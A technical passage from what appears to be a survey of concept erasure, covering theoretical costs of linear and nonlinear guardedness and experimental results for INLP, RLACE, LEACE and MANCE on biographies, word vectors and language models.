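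Calmon and colleagues show that this minimum is achievable when X consists of the private variable and an independent part W. Releasing only W keeps H(X|Z) bits and reveals nothing about the private variable. Also releasing the private variable for a random share of people reaches other points on the line.

In the opposite case, the private variable Z determines X completely, as when political preference alone determines a rating. Any information R carries about X is then also information about Z, so an R that is independent of Z carries no information about X.

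*Bottleneck Problems* (2020) uses the term perfect privacy for an R that is independent of the private variable Z but not of X. According to *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, this is always possible when X has more possible values than Z. An eraser assigns each vector a probability of producing a given output, and the average of these probabilities must be the same in every category. These conditions give fewer equations than there are vectors, so they always have a solution in which the probabilities differ between vectors.

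It can fail when X has as few values as Z. If X is 1 for three quarters of women and one quarter of men, and 0 for everyone else, R can be independent of gender only if it carries no information about X. The proof is the same as for binary targets, with X in place of Y.

Real representations have far more possible vectors than there are categories, so some information can always survive. These results do not guarantee that it is the information a particular head needs.

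### Equal averages and independence under squared error

For squared error, we can calculate exactly how much loss independence adds and compare it with the loss added by only equalizing the groups' average predictions. As before, g(X) = E[Y|X] is the ideal prediction, and using a prediction h instead adds the average of (g(X) − h)² to the loss, so the task is to change the ideal predictions as little as possible.

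*Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) and *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) find the smallest change that makes the predictions independent of the concept. Their answer uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For distributions of single numbers, its square is the average squared difference between values of the same rank, such as the two medians or the two 90th percentiles.

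An independent prediction has the same distribution in every category. The least excess loss is therefore the smallest weighted average of squared distances from the categories' distributions of g(X) to one common distribution, which is called their Wasserstein barycentre. Because the distance pairs values by rank, the best common value at each rank is the weighted average of the categories' values there. If Q_z(t) is the ideal prediction at rank t in category z, the cost is

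$$\int_0^1 \operatorname{Var}_Z\big(Q_Z(t)\big)\,dt .$$

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the optimal rule with salaries. The rule takes the ideal salary prediction for a candidate and finds its rank among the ideal predictions for her group. It then averages that prediction with the one at the same rank in the other group, weighting each by the size of its group. Two candidates with the same rank in their groups therefore get the same prediction.

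Equal averages require less. A predictor can shift each group's predictions by a constant until the averages match, which costs the variance of the group averages:

$$\operatorname{Var}_Z\big(\mathbb E[g(X)\mid Z]\big).$$

This is also the lower bound for a linear head on linearly guarded vectors.

Suppose half the writers are women. The ideal predictions for women are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and those for men are normally distributed with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 3. The table shows how predictions change at three ranks within each group.

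| Rank in group | Ideal: women, men | Equal averages: women, men | Independent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th percentile | −0.5, −3.5 | −1, −3 | −2 |
| Median | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 84th percentile | 1.5, 2.5 | 1, 3 | 2 |

Equal averages move every prediction by 0.5, for a cost of 0.25. Independence also requires the spreads to match, so both groups end up with a standard deviation of 2. For normal distributions, its cost is the variance of the averages plus the variance of the standard deviations:

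$$0.25+1=1.25 .$$

If the standard deviations had been equal, both requirements would have cost 0.25.

In general, requiring independence raises the lowest possible error by the average over ranks of the variance between groups, while requiring equal averages raises it by the variance of the groups' overall averages. The first increase is always at least as large as the second. They are equal only when the groups differ by the same amount at every rank, so that their distributions have the same shape, as in the earlier sentence-length example, where the topic added or subtracted 3 words in both groups. Each requirement raised the error by 4 there, so the linear head, with an error of 29, did as well as any head could under independence.

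The loss can therefore be much larger than the averages alone suggest. Zhao and colleagues also give a lower bound for squared error, based on the correlation between the concept and the target. For a binary concept and a target that X determines, this bound equals the variance of the group averages. In the example with unequal spreads, the bound is 0.25, a fifth of the true loss.

The exact result assumes that the predictor has access to the category, as it does when X determines Z, and that the ideal predictions in each category have a continuous distribution. If several people in a category share the same ideal prediction, the predictor may have to break ties at random. If X does not determine the category, the formula is still a lower bound, but the true loss may be higher because the predictor can no longer adjust each category's predictions differently.

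Applying the rule requires estimating the distribution of predictions in each group, which can be done with unlabelled examples. Chzhen and colleagues prove that with N examples in each group, the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions after the adjustment averages at most 6/√(N + 1), which is 0.06 for 10,000 examples per group. The guarantee holds for any data and any initial predictor, but it covers only a single number per person. Making a whole vector independent of the concept is a much harder estimation problem.

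The theorem of Le Gouic and colleagues also covers predictors that reduce the difference between the groups' averages without eliminating it. In the normal example, halving the difference from 1 to 0.5 requires moving each prediction by 0.25, which adds 0.0625 to the loss. This is a quarter of the loss added by making the averages equal.

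## Constraints between the two: matching covariances, kernels and efficient probes

Some standards fall between linear guardedness, which blocks all linear probes, and independence, which blocks every probe. For example, a standard might block all quadratic probes, or all probes that a computer could run in a reasonable time.

### Why the least cost can only rise

Let 𝒜(𝒱) be the set of edited representations that an eraser can compute from X and that guard the concept against every probe in the family 𝒱. If a family 𝒱₂ contains every probe in 𝒱₁, then any R that defeats 𝒱₂ also defeats 𝒱₁. The set 𝒜(𝒱₂) therefore lies inside 𝒜(𝒱₁), and the lowest cost in a smaller set cannot be below the lowest cost in the larger one:

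$$\inf_{R\in\mathcal A(\mathcal V_2)}\text{cost}(R)\ \ge\ \inf_{R\in\mathcal A(\mathcal V_1)}\text{cost}(R).$$

The cost can be the excess loss, the loss of a refitted linear head, or the size of the edit, as long as both sides use the same measure.

The argument compares only the best erasers for each standard. An eraser that meets a weak standard can still hurt prediction more than one that meets a strong standard. On the four values 1, 2, 3 and 4, LEACE guarded only against linear probes but destroyed both bits, while free-form LEACE made R independent of gender and kept one bit. The argument also requires one family of probes to contain the other, which is not true for some of the kernel probes below.

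### Matching averages and covariances

A quadratic probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and their pairwise products, so it is a linear probe on a longer vector that lists both. Applying the equal-averages theorem to this vector shows that R is guarded against quadratic probes exactly when every category has the same averages and the same covariance matrix. Quirke and Belrose prove more generally that R is guarded against polynomial probes of degree N if every category has the same average for each product of up to N coordinates, and that this condition is also necessary for log loss.

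When R meets the quadratic standard, the output of any linear head has the same average and the same variance in every category. The least rise in squared error follows from this. Suppose X determines the concept, and the ideal predictions in category z have average μ_z and standard deviation σ_z. Changing a distribution's standard deviation from σ_z to s moves its values by a mean squared distance of at least (σ_z − s)², on top of any shift in the average, and simple rescaling achieves this minimum. The least rise for a linear head is therefore

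$$\operatorname{Var}_Z(\mu_Z)+\operatorname{Var}_Z(\sigma_Z).$$

The table compares this with linear guardedness and statistical independence for two groups of equal size. Its first row is the earlier example of unequal spreads.

| Ideal predictions in the two groups | Equal averages | Equal averages and variances | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, averages 0.5 and −0.5, standard deviations 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
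| 0, 3, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first row, all of the extra prediction error comes from matching the variances, because both groups are normal. In the second row, the averages and variances already match, so the error increases only when independence is required.

Singh and colleagues derived the smallest edit that gives one group the average and covariance of another by applying an affine map to the first group and leaving the second alone. If the first group has average μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the second has μ′ and Σ′, the map is

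$$x\ \mapsto\ \mu'+\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma'\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu).$$

With a single coordinate, the product of matrices is the ratio of the two standard deviations. In the earlier example of two normal groups that differ only in variance, the standard deviations are 1 for men and 3 for women, so the map divides every woman's value by 3. Both groups then have the same distribution, and a nonlinear probe's accuracy falls from 74% to 50%. QLEACE instead moves both groups to a standard deviation of 2, which reduces the mean squared edit from 2 to 1. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) makes the corresponding point about steering, that for normal groups shifting the average is optimal only if the covariances agree.

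Both methods need to know which group each vector belongs to. Singh and colleagues predicted gender with a small neural network that was 96.8% accurate on biographies, so their edited vectors are a function of X after all. Errors in the prediction make the matching less accurate. In the one-coordinate example, if we guess each person's gender from X as well as possible and divide by 3 the values guessed to be women's, the men end up with a variance of 0.57 and the women with 1.28.

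On the biographies, mean-and-covariance matching reduced bias more than LEACE did, but it also lowered accuracy slightly more. For BERT's vectors, the typical gap between the rates at which a classifier correctly identified women's and men's professions was 0.155 before any edit, 0.137 after LEACE and 0.093 after matching. Accuracy was 79.9%, 79.7% and 78.5% respectively. With GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, accuracy was also about one point lower after matching than after LEACE. Matching also broke up gender clusters. About 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours now shared its gender, which is what chance would give.

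### Covariance matching without the label

If an affine eraser applies the same map, r(x) = Px + c, to both groups, their covariances match afterwards only if PDPᵀ = 0, where D is the difference between the original covariance matrices. P can meet this condition by combining coordinates whose differences cancel. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 2 and 1 for women and 1 and 2 for men, their sum has variance 3 in both groups, so the eraser can keep the sum.

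If one group has the larger variance in every direction, the differences in variance can't cancel, so P has to be zero. In the earlier example of 1,000 coordinates with variances 1 and 1.2, an affine eraser therefore has to delete the entire vector. In general, if D has p positive and q negative eigenvalues in d dimensions, the eraser can keep at most d − max(p, q) dimensions. When D is invertible, that is at most half of them, whereas LEACE deletes one dimension for a binary concept.

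Practical methods therefore impose weaker constraints. Quirke and Belrose's label-free variant, ALF-QLEACE, applies LEACE and then repeatedly deletes the direction in which some category's covariance differs most from the average. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) deletes only two such directions before making nonlinear edits.

ALF-QLEACE did little to hide the objects in normalised CIFAR-10 photographs. A simple feedforward network's difficulty score was 8.94, not far above its 8.49 after LEACE. For ConvNeXt V2, the score was 4.92, slightly lower than for unedited images. Quirke and Belrose speculated that deleting high-variance directions acts like data augmentation and makes learning easier, but their test was inconclusive.

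### A pair of groups that matching cannot equalise

Suppose men's vectors take the values 0, 3, 5 and 6 equally often, and women's take 1, 2, 4 and 7. Both groups have an average of 3.5 and an average square of 17.5, so the matching map leaves every value unchanged. Yet no value occurs in both groups, so a nonlinear probe can identify gender every time. The average cubes are 92 and 104, so even a cubic probe can recover some information about gender.

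Cubic probes also fail on larger sets built the same way. The men's numbers above have an even number of ones in binary, and the women's have an odd number. Sorting the numbers from 0 to 2^(N+1) − 1 by this rule gives two groups with the same average for every power up to the Nth. This is because, for any polynomial, the sum of its values over the first group minus the sum over the second equals the result of taking differences of the polynomial N + 1 times, at steps of 1, 2, 4 and so on. Each difference lowers the degree by one, so a polynomial of degree N or less becomes zero.

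If X has 2^(N+1) equally likely values, split evenly between the groups, an eraser can relabel them in this way. This blocks every polynomial probe of degree N and adds no excess loss for any target. For an unrestricted head, the minimum excess loss can therefore stay at zero up to any finite degree and rise to I(Z;Y) only beyond that degree.

The excess loss rises sooner when there are fewer values. With the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, each group has only two. The sum of two numbers and the sum of their squares determine the pair, so a deterministic eraser that blocks quadratic probes has to give both groups the same two values. R is then independent of gender, and the excess loss for the earlier two-word target jumps from 0 to 0.53 bits. A random eraser can avoid this by replacing each of the four values with one of two new values chosen at random, giving the men 0, 3, 5 and 6 and the women 1,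 2, 4 and 7.

### Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space

Kernel methods extend linear probes to much longer lists of features. A kernel κ(x, y) measures the similarity of two vectors and equals the dot product of their feature lists, φ(x)·φ(y), so a program can fit a linear probe to the features without writing them out. For vectors with two coordinates, the kernel (x·y + 1)² has six features:

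$$1,\quad \sqrt2\,x_1,\quad \sqrt2\,x_2,\quad x_1^2,\quad x_2^2,\quad \sqrt2\,x_1x_2 .$$

The Gaussian kernel, which decays with the squared distance between x and y, has infinitely many.

Kernel erasure applies a linear eraser to φ(x) instead of x. Shao and colleagues extended SAL this way. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) did the same for RLACE, using 1,024 features to approximate the kernel's full set of features.

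In the four-point arrangement with women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), only the last of the six features has different averages in the two groups. The eraser deletes that feature, and no linear probe on the remaining five can find gender. But two of the five are multiples of x₁ and x₂, and a probe that multiplies them recovers the deleted feature. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, criticize both methods for stopping only linear probes within the chosen feature space.

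Turning the edited features back into an ordinary vector is also a problem, because no vector has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₁x₂ = 0. Ravfogel and colleagues train a network to produce vectors whose features come close to the edited ones and have little of the deleted feature. On the four points, the network's training loss is lowest when it moves (1, 1) to about (0.69, 0.69) and (1, −1) to about (0.69, −0.69), so x₁x₂ is still positive for women and negative for men.

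They tested their method on word vectors labelled as male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, probes with every kernel were over 99% accurate. The table gives the accuracy of several probes after erasure. In the first column of results, the probe has the same kernel and settings as the eraser. In the next three, the probes have fixed settings that differ from the eraser's.

| Kernel used to erase | Same kernel and settings | Polynomial probe | Gaussian probe | Laplace probe | Small neural network |
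|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |

Protection did not transfer even to another polynomial kernel with different settings. The nonlinear erasers did no better than the linear one against the neural network. Combining several kernels did not help either. *LEACE* reports that erasers fitted with one kernel, including the kernel version of SAL, generalise poorly to others.

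The failure is consistent with the ordering argument, which guarantees protection only against smaller families. Different kernels weight and combine the coordinates differently, so an eraser that removes one direction from one list of features may leave the concept in another. In a separate test on BERT's vectors, erasing gender with a Gaussian kernel still lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on professions from 76.9% to 74.2%.

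### The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

A stricter use of kernels is to check the features of the finished vector R, φ(R), instead of deleting a feature and hoping that the result survives the trip back. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) adds up the squared covariances between every feature of R and every feature of the concept:

$$\operatorname{HSIC}(R,Z)=\big\lVert\operatorname{Cov}\big(\varphi(R),\psi(Z)\big)\big\rVert^2 .$$

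Here ψ(Z) can be the list of category indicators Zᵢ. For two equally large groups, HSIC is then one eighth of the squared distance between the groups' average features. With the linear kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when R is linearly guarded.

To estimate HSIC from n examples, fill one n × n matrix K with the similarities κ(rᵢ, rⱼ) and another, L, with 1 for each pair from the same category and 0 for the rest. With H = I − 11ᵀ/n, which subtracts averages, the usual estimate is

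$$\widehat{\operatorname{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{trace}(KHLH).$$

A kernel is characteristic if two distributions with the same average features must be identical. For such a kernel, an HSIC of zero means that R has the same distribution in every category, so R and Z are independent. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. Its average features amount to a group's distribution blurred by a bell curve. Blurring multiplies each frequency component by a positive number, so two distributions that agree after blurring must have agreed before. The quadratic kernel is not characteristic, since its HSIC is zero for the groups 0, 3, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 4, 7.

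Those positive numbers become extremely small at high frequencies, so a small HSIC is much weaker evidence of independence than an HSIC of zero. Suppose R follows a standard normal distribution overall, but its density is multiplied by 1 + cos(10r) for women and 1 − cos(10r) for men. Women's values then cluster in narrow bands about 0.63 apart, and men's values cluster in the gaps between them. A probe that tests for these bands predicts gender correctly 82% of the time, and R leaks 0.44 bits about gender. For the two-word target, that much leakage lowers the minimum excess loss from 0.53 bits to 0.09 bits.

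With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the true HSIC in this example is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is too small to detect with 10,000 examples. The estimate from a sample of that size averages about 2 × 10⁻⁵ even when R is independent of gender, because random differences between the groups never cancel exactly. With a kernel of width 0.1, HSIC is 0.011, which would be easy to detect with the same sample.

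Narrowing the kernel doesn't always help. When vectors have hundreds of coordinates, few pairs of examples are close enough to count as similar under a narrow kernel, so K is almost the identity matrix and the estimate barely depends on the labels. Akbari and colleagues explain that any finite-sample test must limit how irregular its functions can be, or it would find patterns in independent data. A small estimate is therefore evidence against smooth dependence at the kernel's scale. Their eraser, Obliviator, trains a network to lower this estimate.

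### Probes limited only by computing time

The last standard before independence is that no computationally feasible probe can recover the concept. *LEACE* notes in a footnote that a representation might contain a concept in encrypted form, which no such probe could decode under standard cryptographic assumptions.

One such eraser uses a one-way permutation, a one-to-one function F that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist but have not proved it. Suppose X consists of the writer's gender, coded as 0 or 1, and other content that is independent of it. The eraser draws a random string s and outputs an R with three parts: the other content, F(s), and the XOR of gender with a bit computed from s that is infeasible to predict from F(s). Because F is one-to-one, F(s) determines s, so R determines gender. I(R;Z) is therefore a full bit, and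 the excess loss is zero for every target, but no feasible probe predicts gender noticeably better than random guessing.

Ordinary encryption with a secret key would not meet this standard. Guardedness has to hold for every probe in the family, including those that nobody would find by training, and a probe with the key built in is small and fast enough to belong to the family.

An equally limited prediction head gains nothing from the encrypted bit. This follows from a bound that holds for any head. Let q(y|R) be the head's probability for target value y, and turn the head into a probe by averaging what each target value reveals about the concept:

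$$f(z\mid R)=\sum_y q(y\mid R)\,P(z\mid y).$$

For example, suppose women account for 90% of the uses of one word and 10% of the uses of another. If the head gives the first word a probability of 80% and the second 20%, the probe gives "woman" a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

Now suppose someone knows both R and the concept. Bayes' rule updates the head's prediction to q(y|R)P(z|y)/f(z|R), and the average log loss of this updated prediction is

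$$\text{loss}(q)+H(Z\mid Y)-\text{loss}(f).$$

If X determines the concept, this cannot be below H(Y|X), since R and Z both come from X. Rearranging gives

$$\text{loss}(q)-H(Y\mid X)\ \ge\ I(Z;Y)-\big[H(Z)-\text{loss}(f)\big].$$

The term in brackets is how much the probe f beats the best constant guess. If R is guarded against a family that contains f, this amount is at most zero, so the head's loss is at least I(Z;Y) above the lowest loss achievable with X. Independence imposes the same lower bound on every head.

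The bound also explains why a softmax head can lose nothing under linear guardedness. The probe f built from such a head is not linear, so linear guardedness does not rule it out. Beyond what the head computes, f needs only one multiplication per target value and category, so under the computational standard it is feasible whenever the head is feasible and the table of P(z|y) is of manageable size. A feasible head then loses at least 0.53 bits on the two-word target, up to a negligible amount, although an unlimited head loses nothing.

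The table becomes unmanageably large if the target is an entire encrypted message. Suppose the message reveals the writer's gender only to someone who can break the cipher, and X already contains the message. Setting R equal to the message prevents every feasible probe from recovering gender and allows perfect prediction, even though I(Z;Y) is 1 bit. A language model's table stays manageable because the model predicts one token at a time, so the table needs only one row per token in the vocabulary.

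*LEACE* conjectures that no feasible method can block all nonlinear probes without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. It also leaves open whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to store the concept in a completely nonlinear form. The network's later layers might then hold information needed to decode the concept, which a newly trained probe would lack. The probe f avoids this problem because it uses the network's own head. If the head's loss exceeds H(Y|X) by less than I(Z;Y), f is certain to recover some of the concept.

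## What linear erasure costs in experiments, and what nonlinear probes still recover

In experiments, linear erasure only slightly worsened the predictions of classifiers that identify a person's profession from a biography. It greatly worsened a frozen language model's predictions when researchers removed part of speech from every layer. Neither result measures how much information the edited vectors lost, because a small neural network can often use information that a linear classifier cannot.

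### Predicting professions from biographies

Many of the measurements use Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) scraped from the web. Each biography has labels for its subject's gender and profession, with 28 professions in all. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the 393,423 biographies that were still online, using 65% for training and 25% for testing. The texts keep their names and pronouns, so gender is easy to predict. In the RLACE experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues predicted it from BERT's vectors with 99.3% accuracy.

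Besides accuracy on professions, these experiments report the true-positive-rate gap. For a profession y, it is

$$\text{gap}_y=P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,\ \text{woman})-P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,\ \text{man}),$$

where Ŷ is the classifier's answer. If a classifier recognises 80% of female nurses and 60% of male nurses, the gap for nurses is 0.2. The overall gap is the root mean square over all 28 professions.

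| Vectors and eraser | Directions deleted | Profession accuracy, before and after | Overall gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, INLP | up to 100 | 78.2%, 80.1% | 0.203, 0.124 |
| Summed word vectors, INLP | up to 150 | 78.1%, 73.0% | 0.184, 0.089 |
| BERT, INLP | up to 300 | 80.9%, 75.2% | 0.184, 0.095 |
| BERT, RLACE | 1 | 79.1%, 78.9% | 0.145, 0.109 |
| BERT, RLACE | 100 | 79.1%, 77.3% | 0.145, 0.102 |
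| BERT, LEACE, original head | 1 | 79.3%, 77.3% | 0.198, 0.084 |
| BERT, LEACE, refitted head | 1 | 79.3%, 78.1% | 0.198, 0.158 |

The three papers trained their classifiers differently, so their starting figures differ and the fairest comparisons are within a paper. In the RLACE rows, deleting one direction lowered the gender probe's accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5% and accuracy on professions by 0.3 points. Deleting 100 directions lowered accuracy on professions by another 1.6 points and hid gender no better. INLP's 5.7-point loss on BERT's vectors probably also came from deleting too much, since it removed up to 300 of their 768 dimensions.

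Accuracy rose after INLP when the representation was word counts. Linear erasure cannot reduce a linear head's minimum loss, so the gain probably came from less overfitting.

The two LEACE rows show that linear guardedness does little to control the gap. Both heads use the same guarded vectors, but refitting raised accuracy by 0.8 points and nearly doubled the gap, from 0.084 to 0.158. Guardedness over the whole dataset does not make a head's average scores equal for women and men within one profession, which is where the gap is measured.

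Erasure also made the remaining gaps less stereotyped. Before LEACE, the gap in favour of women was larger in professions with more women (correlation 0.867). After erasure, the correlation with the original head fell to 0.392. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the simpler approach of deleting names and pronouns from the text, and still found a correlation of 0.71 when using summed word vectors. INLP reduced the correlation to 0.425 on the same type of vectors, with the names and pronouns left in.

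### Gender in word vectors after linear erasure

Early methods for debiasing word vectors removed a few directions that researchers had chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she". Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that these methods mostly hid the bias, since words that had leaned towards the same gender stayed close together.

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated their tests on GloVe word vectors after INLP. They labelled the 7,500 most male-leaning and 7,500 most female-leaning words by their position along the "he"–"she" direction, and added 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% before erasure to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Deleting ten hand-picked directions instead left it at 80.7%.

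A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, the probe that Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance on the same vectors. Both probes are nonlinear, but only one recovered gender, so a single failed probe is weak evidence that a concept is gone. RLACE left at least as much information behind in the kernel experiments described earlier, where a small neural network was 97% accurate after linear erasure.

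Neighbouring words also kept much of the old pattern. For each profession word, the researchers counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbours had originally leaned towards one gender. The correlation between this count and the word's own original bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. They caution that some of what remains is harmless, since "chemist", for example, may stay close to other scientific words that once leaned male because their meanings are related.

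The vectors improved on the one general measure of usefulness that the paper highlights. On SimLex-999, the correlation between vector similarities and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489.

### How the cost grows when the concept predicts the target

In a controlled test, the same team trained a classifier to label tweets as positive or negative and used INLP to hide whether each tweet was in African American or Standard American English. Both dialects and both sentiments were equally common, but the researchers varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated. At the 80% setting, for example, 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones were in African American English.

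| Positive tweets in African American English | Accuracy, before and after INLP | Gap, before and after INLP | Accuracy expected with equal answer rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76%, 75% | 0.19, 0.16 | 76% |
| 60% | 78%, 74% | 0.29, 0.22 | 73% |
| 70% | 81%, 66% | 0.38, 0.24 | 68% |
| 80% | 84%, 67% | 0.45, 0.15 | 63% |

The last column is a rough calculation that does not come from the paper. It assumes that a classifier can predict a tweet's sentiment from its wording with 76% accuracy in either dialect, as in the first row, and that it must predict "positive" equally often for both dialects. At 80%, predictions based on wording alone would be positive for 65.6% of tweets in African American English and 34.4% of the others. To equalise these rates, the classifier has to change 15.6% of its predictions in each dialect. About 93% of those predictions were correct before the change, so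 accuracy falls by 13 points, from 76% to 63%.

INLP's results are within four points of the calculated values in every row. Much of the loss is therefore to be expected when the dialects are treated alike but their rates of positive tweets differ. The classifier can no longer use dialect as a clue, and it also has to change some predictions that were correct based on the wording.

### Part of speech in a single layer of BERT

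Profession classifiers are linear, and their designers can refit them with little compute. A language model has many nonlinear layers after the edit, and researchers usually leave them frozen. Elazar and colleagues (2021) used such edits in amnesic probing, a method that removes a concept from a model's vectors and treats the damage to its predictions as a measure of how much the model relies on that concept.

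The original experiment used INLP to erase the concept. *LEACE* repeats the experiment on BERT with part of speech as the concept, editing one layer at a time and letting the remaining layers run unchanged. INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, while LEACE deleted only 17. The control deleted a random 18-dimensional subspace, so it is a fair comparison for LEACE but not for INLP.

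The two erasers lead to different conclusions about where part of speech matters most in the model. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, so the paper concludes that part of speech matters most there. Linear probes detect part of speech most easily in earlier layers.

The late peak could also arise because later edits leave fewer nonlinear layers to recover part of speech from whatever LEACE left behind. Many such layers follow an early edit, but almost none follow an edit to layer 11 of 12. The effect of a single edit may therefore depend on the chance of recovery as well as on how much the model uses the concept.

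### Part of speech in every layer

Concept scrubbing, the procedure used in the earlier LLaMA 7B experiment, blocks that route by applying LEACE at every layer. *LEACE* scrubs seven language models by editing the input to each block just after the step that normalises its length. It fits the erasers on about 4 million automatically part-of-speech-tagged tokens and measures the loss on another 4 million. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text. The last column is the loss of a predictor that ignores context and predicts each token with a probability equal to its overall frequency.

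| Model | Unedited | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
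| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* interprets these results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. That may well be true, but lost information cannot account for all of the damage. However much an eraser deletes, a retrained head can always ignore its input and predict each token at its overall frequency. For any edited representation R, therefore,

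$$H(Y\mid R)\le H(Y),$$

and H(Y) is at most 2.66 bits per byte for the Pythia models. After LEACE, Pythia 6.9B had a loss of 3.57. At least 0.91 bits of its 2.93-bit increase must therefore come from frozen layers that misread the edited vectors. The same is true of at least 0.54 bits for Pythia 12B, and SAL pushed all seven models above the frequency baseline.

LLaMA stayed below the baseline after LEACE, so this argument does not apply to it directly, but its increase is also suspiciously large. LLaMA 7B's loss rose by 1.04 bits per byte, or roughly 4.2 bits per token at about four bytes per token. Eighteen equally common tags, the number in the BERT experiment, would have an entropy of 4.17 bits, and real tags have less because their frequencies are far from equal. The loss per token therefore rose by more than the information needed to specify a word's part of speech. That amount is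 not a strict limit on how much hiding the concept could raise the loss, because the edits hide the tags of all earlier words as well as the latest one. Still, the comparison suggests that misread vectors account for part of LLaMA's increase too.

The random control does not settle whether the model uses part of speech. It deletes as many directions as LEACE, but a random subspace of 17 directions contains on average only 0.4% of the variance in LLaMA 7B's 4,096-dimensional vectors. The directions for part of speech may contain far more, in which case deleting them would disturb the frozen layers more even if the model did not use part of speech.

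The procedure edits only the input to each block, so the last block's output reaches the prediction head unedited. Because part of speech may be linearly recoverable from that output, the earlier lower bounds for linear and softmax heads do not apply to these losses.

The paper argues that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech. The LEACE experiment may overestimate it too, because placing the vectors differently or retraining the later layers somewhat might reduce the loss further. The figures are best read as the damage that this edit does to these frozen models. *LEACE* calls for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech.

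### Nonlinear leakage in 13 language models

*LEACE* did not report how well nonlinear probes could recover the concept after erasure. Avitan and colleagues measured this on the middle layers of 13 language models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts, and for each one they tracked a control concept that the eraser should leave intact. They erased gender in Bias in Bios and tracked profession, erased whether a response is safe and tracked its helpfulness, and erased sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and tracked which answer is preferred.

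After each edit, they trained a new neural network with 128 hidden units to recover the erased concept. The table gives its accuracy averaged over the 13 models, with the change in accuracy on the control concept in brackets.

| Concept | Always guessing the majority | After LEACE | After LEACE and two covariance directions | After MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% (0.0) | 56.3% (−0.9) | 56.0% (−0.4) |
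| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% (+0.2) | 68.7% (−1.6) | 53.9% (−1.4) |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% (+0.8) | 62.5% (+0.8) | 51.2% (0.0) |

LEACE therefore did almost no damage on average, but a small neural network could still recover much of each concept. How much it recovered varied widely between models. After LEACE, the network identified gender with 88.9% accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B and 63.8% in Gemma 2 9B. INLP left slightly less of the concepts recoverable than LEACE did overall. Among edits that lowered accuracy on the control concept by at most one point, the network beat the majority guess by an average of 15.2 points after INLP and 19.1 after LEACE.

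For sycophancy, INLP nearly solves the problem, and so does LEACE when two covariance directions are also removed. LEACE alone does not, since the network was still 92.0% accurate on Mistral 7B afterwards. Avitan and colleagues' statement that linear erasure already solves the problem for sycophancy is therefore too broad.

MANCE, their method, removes most of what remains. It trains a neural network to detect the concept and computes, for each vector, the direction that changes the network's output fastest. It keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby unedited vectors also vary, so the edited vector still resembles a natural one. It then moves the vector by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours. MANCE repeats this for 60 rounds, training a new network every eighth round. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and deletes the two covariance directions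 mentioned earlier.

Adding MANCE's rounds after LEACE reduced the leakage from 19.1 points to 1.5 with the same one-point limit on damage. After INLP, the leakage fell from 15.2 to 1.8. Restricting the direction of each step mattered, because a version of MANCE++ that took steps of similar size in unrestricted directions left between 6 and 10 points of leakage.

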